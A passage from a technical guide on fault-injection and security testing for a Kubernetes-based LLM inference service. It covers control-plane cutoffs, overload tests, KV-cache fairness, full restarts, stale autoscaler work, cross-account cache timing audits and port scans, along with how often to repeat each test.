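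| Test | What to watch | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cut the machines off from the control plane for 90 minutes | Success rate and TTFT, failed cache refreshes, failed credential renewals | Both measures stay normal during the cut and for an hour afterward, and alerts fire within three minutes |
| 2. Overload the control plane | API server response times and rejections, TTFT | An emergency command works within a minute at peak load, TTFT stays normal, and the API server recovers within five minutes after the load stops |
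| 3. Fill the KV cache from one account | Another account's 99th-percentile TTFT, preemption count, cache use | The other account's TTFT stays below four seconds, and preemptions stay at their normal level |
| 4. Restart the whole cluster | Time to the first answer and to full capacity, load on the model store and image registry | Half the engines answer within 15 minutes and all within 30, without improvised repairs |
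| 5. Release a paused controller | Engines added and removed per minute, engines running | The service always has enough engines for current demand |
| 6. Time the cache from two accounts | TTFT and cached-token counts | The test detects caching within one account but not between the two |
| 7. Scan from an inference machine | Ports that accept connections, replies to management commands | Only connections on the approved list succeed, and every management command fails |

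The cut-off test comes first because tests 2, 4 and 5 can disable the control plane by accident, and the operator should know by then that customers wouldn't notice the outage. The cache and port tests barely disturb the service and can run at any time.

### Limiting harm to customers

AWS recommends trying each fault outside production first, then in production at a quiet time. If a test is too risky for customer traffic, the operator can send artificial requests to production hardware instead. AWS also advises against running a test that the operator expects the service to fail, since the operator will learn more from the test after fixing the known problem. The support team should know when each test will happen.

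Every test needs a stop condition, such as an error rate above 0.5% for one minute. AWS's fault-injection service accepts up to five stop conditions per test and can undo the fault automatically. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* recommends having extra capacity ready when testing with real traffic, in case the automatic protections fail.

The method for ending a test must not depend on anything the test disables. If firewall rules cut the machines off from the API server, engineers can't use the API server to remove those rules. A timer on each machine that deletes the rules after 90 minutes is safer. Engineers may also lose their normal login. AWS warns that its identity service is unavailable when Kubernetes clusters on its Outposts hardware are disconnected, so engineers need certificates they saved beforehand.

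AWS's *Best practices for stability through network disconnections* recommends sending measurements to a second, local monitoring system. Without one, the operator may have no record of the most important part of the test.

### Cutting the machines off

The test should block everything on the control-plane side, including the API server, the credential issuer, the image registry and the model store. A common false pass occurs when the test blocks only the API server and machines continue to renew their credentials. Another occurs when the firewall blocks new connections but leaves existing ones open, so the kubelets' watches continue to deliver updates.

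The firewall should drop messages instead of rejecting them. A program that gets an immediate error can switch to its stored data, while one that gets no answer may tie up resources while it waits for a long timeout. Google recommends testing both an unavailable dependency and one that never responds.

Disconnecting only a few machines doesn't simulate a control-plane outage. AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections* reports what happened when AWS engineers disconnected nodes from EKS, the company's managed Kubernetes service. When every node lost contact, Kubernetes canceled the evictions that would have removed their pods, and the pods kept running. When fewer than 55% of a zone's nodes lost contact, Kubernetes waited five minutes and 40 seconds, then marked their pods for eviction and started replacements elsewhere. If the operator disconnects only 20 of the 200 machines,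 the test measures how Kubernetes replaces pods from failed machines.

A separate test cluster avoids this problem, but its size can change the result. In clusters of three nodes or fewer, Kubernetes evicts pods even when most nodes are unreachable. When most but not all nodes are unreachable in a larger cluster, ordinary Kubernetes stops evictions if the cluster has four to 50 nodes, but may only slow them if it has more. EKS raises the 50-node threshold to 100,000. On ordinary Kubernetes, a 20-machine test could therefore pass even though the 200-machine cluster would lose engines.

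During the cut, the operator should restart one gateway and one GPU machine. Restarting the gateway will show whether it saved its list of engines to disk. The GPU machine's engine will probably stay down until the machine can reach the API server again. AWS says engineers can't start the machine's pods by hand with the usual local tool. The service passes the test if it loses only that engine.

Programs other than the engine can fail too. AWS warns that the agent for Cilium, a common networking program, restarts continually when it can't reach the control plane. If Cilium also announces the service's addresses to the rest of the network, those announcements may stop and customers may lose their route to healthy engines. Cilium 1.17 has an optional setting that improves this.

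### Fifteen minutes and ninety minutes

Suppose the gateway in the 200-machine service refreshes its DNS cache every minute and discards the records after 20 minutes without an answer. Each engine gets a new certificate from the control plane every five minutes. Each certificate lasts 60 minutes, and the gateway refuses engines whose certificates have expired.

The operator cuts all 200 machines off from the control plane for 15 minutes, and every request succeeds. This proves very little, because nothing expires in the first 15 minutes. A service that fails after 20 minutes without its control plane would give the same result as one that can run for days.

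A 90-minute test exposes both problems. The operator runs it without customer traffic so that the test can continue after the first failure. It uses two kinds of request: one finds an engine by name through the gateway's DNS cache, and the other uses a saved address. Requests by name start failing 19 to 20 minutes after the cut. Requests to saved addresses keep working until the certificates expire, 55 to 60 minutes after the cut. If the operator sent only requests by name, it would have to fix the DNS cache and repeat the test before discovering the certificate problem.

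Measurements have to continue after the network comes back, because engines can be evicted while the machines are reconnecting. AWS's *Host credentials through network disconnections* explains that one of the company's credential systems waits longer after each failed renewal, up to 30 minutes. Machines can therefore return at different times, and Kubernetes may move pods from those still missing to those already back. In the example, once 91 machines have returned, the other 109 make up 54.5% of the cluster, just below the 55% threshold. Kubernetes could then mark their engines for eviction. The replacements would find no free GPUs, and the original engines would stop as their machines reconnected.

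The operator might fix the certificate problem by extending certificates to 12 hours, the longest AWS allows with its other credential system for these machines. The 90-minute test would then pass without reaching the new limit. Passing is enough if the service only has to survive 90-minute outages, but it doesn't establish static stability, which has no time limit.

Lifetimes can also add up. If a local program issues the engines' certificates and its own credential lasts 60 minutes, it could issue a 60-minute certificate just before that credential expires. Engines could then run for almost two hours after the cut, so a 90-minute test would again be too short. If the lifetimes are very long, the operator can shorten them all on a test cluster, for example from 12 hours to ten minutes, and see what happens when they expire.

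### Overloading the control plane

OpenAI's staging test before its December 2024 outage didn't reveal the problem because the cluster was too small. Testing at full size doesn't require hundreds of GPUs, because most of the control plane's work doesn't depend on the nodes' hardware. In *GKE at 65,000 nodes*, Massri and Przychodzeń (2025) built a 65,000-node cluster from machines without GPUs and filled it with containers that only slept. In their benchmark, 99% of API calls took less than 400 milliseconds, compared with a limit of one second. Google runs the benchmark regularly in its automated tests.

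For the fictional service, a three-hour test on 200 small machines would cost $60, assuming each machine costs ten cents an hour. The operator should install every agent that runs in production and create as many pods, passwords and settings as production has, because an API server with few stored objects has short lists and can pass easily. Kubernetes' *clusterloader2* (2025) describes the project's official tool for this, which brings a cluster to a chosen state at a chosen speed and measures its performance.

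Massri and Przychodzeń tested heavy but normal use. To test protection from faulty software, the operator also has to make an agent on every node send resource-intensive requests at once. Meanwhile, an engineer tries to remove the agent using the emergency credentials. The agents must use their usual accounts, since an administrator account may bypass the limits under test.

Google recommends increasing the load until the system breaks, then going further. Load should rise gradually in one run and suddenly in another, because caches can adapt to a gradual increase. The operator should also measure how far the load has to fall before the system recovers. If a control plane fails at 1,000 requests per second but recovers only below 200, engineers will have to shut off most of its clients to restore it.

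Full-size tests cost more for larger services. Kubernetes (2016) described running real 2,000-node clusters at least once per release and using a simulator, Kubemark, for more frequent tests.

If a full-size test is impossible, the operator can model how load grows. Suppose a new agent makes the API servers use 10 seconds of processor time per minute with 50 nodes and 30 seconds with 100. For N nodes, this formula fits both measurements:

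processor seconds per minute = 0.1 × N + 0.002 × N²

At 5,000 nodes, the formula predicts 50,500 seconds of processor time per minute, or about 842 fully busy cores. A straight line through the same two measurements predicts only 33 cores. A third measurement at 200 nodes would help decide between them, because the formula predicts 100 seconds there and the line predicts 70.

A prediction this far beyond the measurements is uncertain. It can show that a change is dangerous but not that it is safe, because a large cluster may hit a memory or connection limit that the small ones never approached.

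### Filling the cache

The KV cache test needs an engine with the same hardware, model and settings as production but no customers. One account sends an ordinary request every second, while another attacks by sending long prompts that ask for long answers. The operator compares the 99th percentile delay for 1,000 ordinary requests before the attack with that for 1,000 during it, because Google warns that an average can hide a delay that affects only some requests. With only 100 requests, the 99th percentile would depend on one or two of them.

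The operator should first run the attack with quotas and fair queuing turned off. If the ordinary account's time to first token doesn't rise, the attack isn't filling the cache, perhaps because the model ends its answers early. Passing the test later with the protections on then wouldn't show that they work. The operator should try Fill and Squeeze as well as attacks that use long answers.

Google suggests letting one client use at most 25% of a server's threads when clients behave very differently. Limiting one client to a quarter of the cache applies the same idea. With any such quota, the operator needs to repeat the test with several hostile accounts to find out how many the service can withstand.

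### Restarting everything

A restart test has to stop the control plane, DNS, the image registry and the engines at the same time. If the operator restarts machines one at a time, the others are still running when each one starts, so the test can't detect two systems that need each other to start.

Data left on the machines can also make a restart look faster than a recovery on replacement machines. In the benchmark by Massri and Przychodzeń, the slowest pod took 20.4 seconds to start when nodes had to download its software image, and between 5 and 6 seconds in the next phase, when they already had it. The image was minimal, and images for AI work are often gigabytes. The operator should run the test once with local copies and once without.

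Google distinguishes between latency caches, which only make replies faster, and capacity caches, which a service needs to handle its normal load. An operator can find out which kind the engines' prefix caches are by sending the restarted test cluster its full load immediately. If the cluster can't keep up, they are capacity caches, and the recovery plan has to bring traffic back gradually. The operator should then measure how long that plan takes.

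Besides its whole-cluster drills, OpenAI promised tests in which engineers deliberately release bad changes to check that its systems detect them and roll them back.

### Releasing a paused controller

The operator can also test a paused controller on the cluster without GPUs by giving the autoscaler invented demand figures. Suppose 200 engines are running when the operator pauses the part that carries out changes. Demand falls until the service needs only 120 engines, and the autoscaler queues the removal of 80. Demand then rises to 190 engines, and the operator ends the pause. If the controller carries out the old removals, the service will have 120 engines, or 63% of what it needs.

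Demand has to change direction during the pause. If it stays constant or only falls, the old instructions are still reasonable, and a faulty controller passes the test. Kubernetes can produce stale work by itself. In AWS's disconnection tests, pods that Kubernetes had marked for eviction kept running on the disconnected machines, and the evictions finished only after the machines reconnected.

### Timing the cache from two accounts

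The cache test can repeat the audit by Gu and colleagues. It would use prompts of 5,000 random letters and compare 250 TTFTs for text another account has just sent with 250 for new text. The researchers used a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for evidence that one set of times tends to be shorter. The test compares the share of replies in each set that had started by a given time, and takes the largest difference between those shares. Fahey alternated the two kinds of request so that changes in server load would affect both equally.

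With 250 timings in each set and the researchers' significance level of 10⁻⁸, the largest difference has to reach about 27 percentage points. Routing can easily keep the difference below that. If the gateway spread requests randomly over 200 engines, the second account's request would reach the engine with the cached text about once in 200 tries. Gu and colleagues sometimes had the first account send its prompt 25 times to reach more servers, but with 200 engines this would raise the chance to only about 12%. An operator can avoid this problem by sending both accounts' requests to one engine. The requests still have to pass through the gateway, because it sets the salt.

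A significance level of 10⁻⁸ suits researchers who want to avoid wrongly accusing a company. An operator should worry more about missing a leak, so any p-value below 0.01 should prompt a second run with 1,000 timings in each set. In that run, a difference of about 14 points would reach 10⁻⁸. Each first run uses about 3.75 million prompt tokens, which would have cost less than a dollar at the prices Gu and colleagues report.

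Before timing can be used to check whether two accounts share a cache, it has to detect caching within a single account. In Fahey's direct tests of OpenAI, timing did not reveal caching within an account, even though the responses showed cached tokens. On Groq, the cached prompts were slower on average. In either case, finding no speedup between two accounts would not show that their caches are separate.

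The engine's own count of cached tokens is better evidence. Because the text is random, even one matching block between accounts is a failure. A service that sells through resellers should repeat the test with two users of the same reseller.

### Scanning from an inference machine

The scan should run from inside an engine's container and again from the machine itself, because different firewall rules may apply to each. It tries every port on every other machine, on the gateway and control plane, and on the cloud's metadata service. Covering all 65,535 TCP ports on 200 machines takes about 13 million attempts, or 22 minutes at 10,000 per second.

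A firewall may slow or block the scanner for sending probes too quickly, which makes open ports look closed. To check for this, the operator can run a harmless program that listens on a port that should be reachable and confirm that the scanner finds it. The scan should also cover any IPv6 addresses the machines have, since firewall rules sometimes cover only IPv4.

A port scan can't distinguish prompts from management commands when an engine accepts both on one port, so the operator also has to send commands such as "pause" to a test engine, both through the gateway and directly from another inference machine. Finally, the operator should try the credentials stored on the inference machine, because an open connection to the API server is much less dangerous if those credentials permit almost nothing.

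### When to repeat the tests

AWS recommends turning each experiment that passes into an automatic test that runs with new releases, and also running experiments at other times. Google's *Testing for Reliability* explains that when a test finds a problem that monitoring would also have found, the team can block the release before the problem reaches customers.

The cache and port tests are easy enough to run before every change to the gateway, engine or network rules. The overload test should run before any new agent is deployed to every node, and whenever the cluster grows beyond the size last tested. The cut-off test could run every three months and after any change to a cache or credential lifetime, with its length recalculated each time. Restarting a whole cluster is more disruptive, so twice a year may be realistic.

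### What the tests can't establish

No test can rule out unknown side channels. The cache test checks for one known signal and can miss it when it is weak. A service that passes may still leak through GPU clock speed, message sizes or something nobody has thought to measure. Similarly, a port scan finds open connections but not flaws in the software behind permitted ones.

Operators also choose which faults to test and usually test them one at a time, but OpenAI's 2024 outage combined an overload, expiring caches and a lockout. An attacker can look for combinations that the tests leave out.

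Detecting rare failures takes more drills than most operators can run. A cluster that fails to restart in half of drills has about a 6% chance of passing four in a row, and one that fails in a tenth of drills has about a 66% chance.
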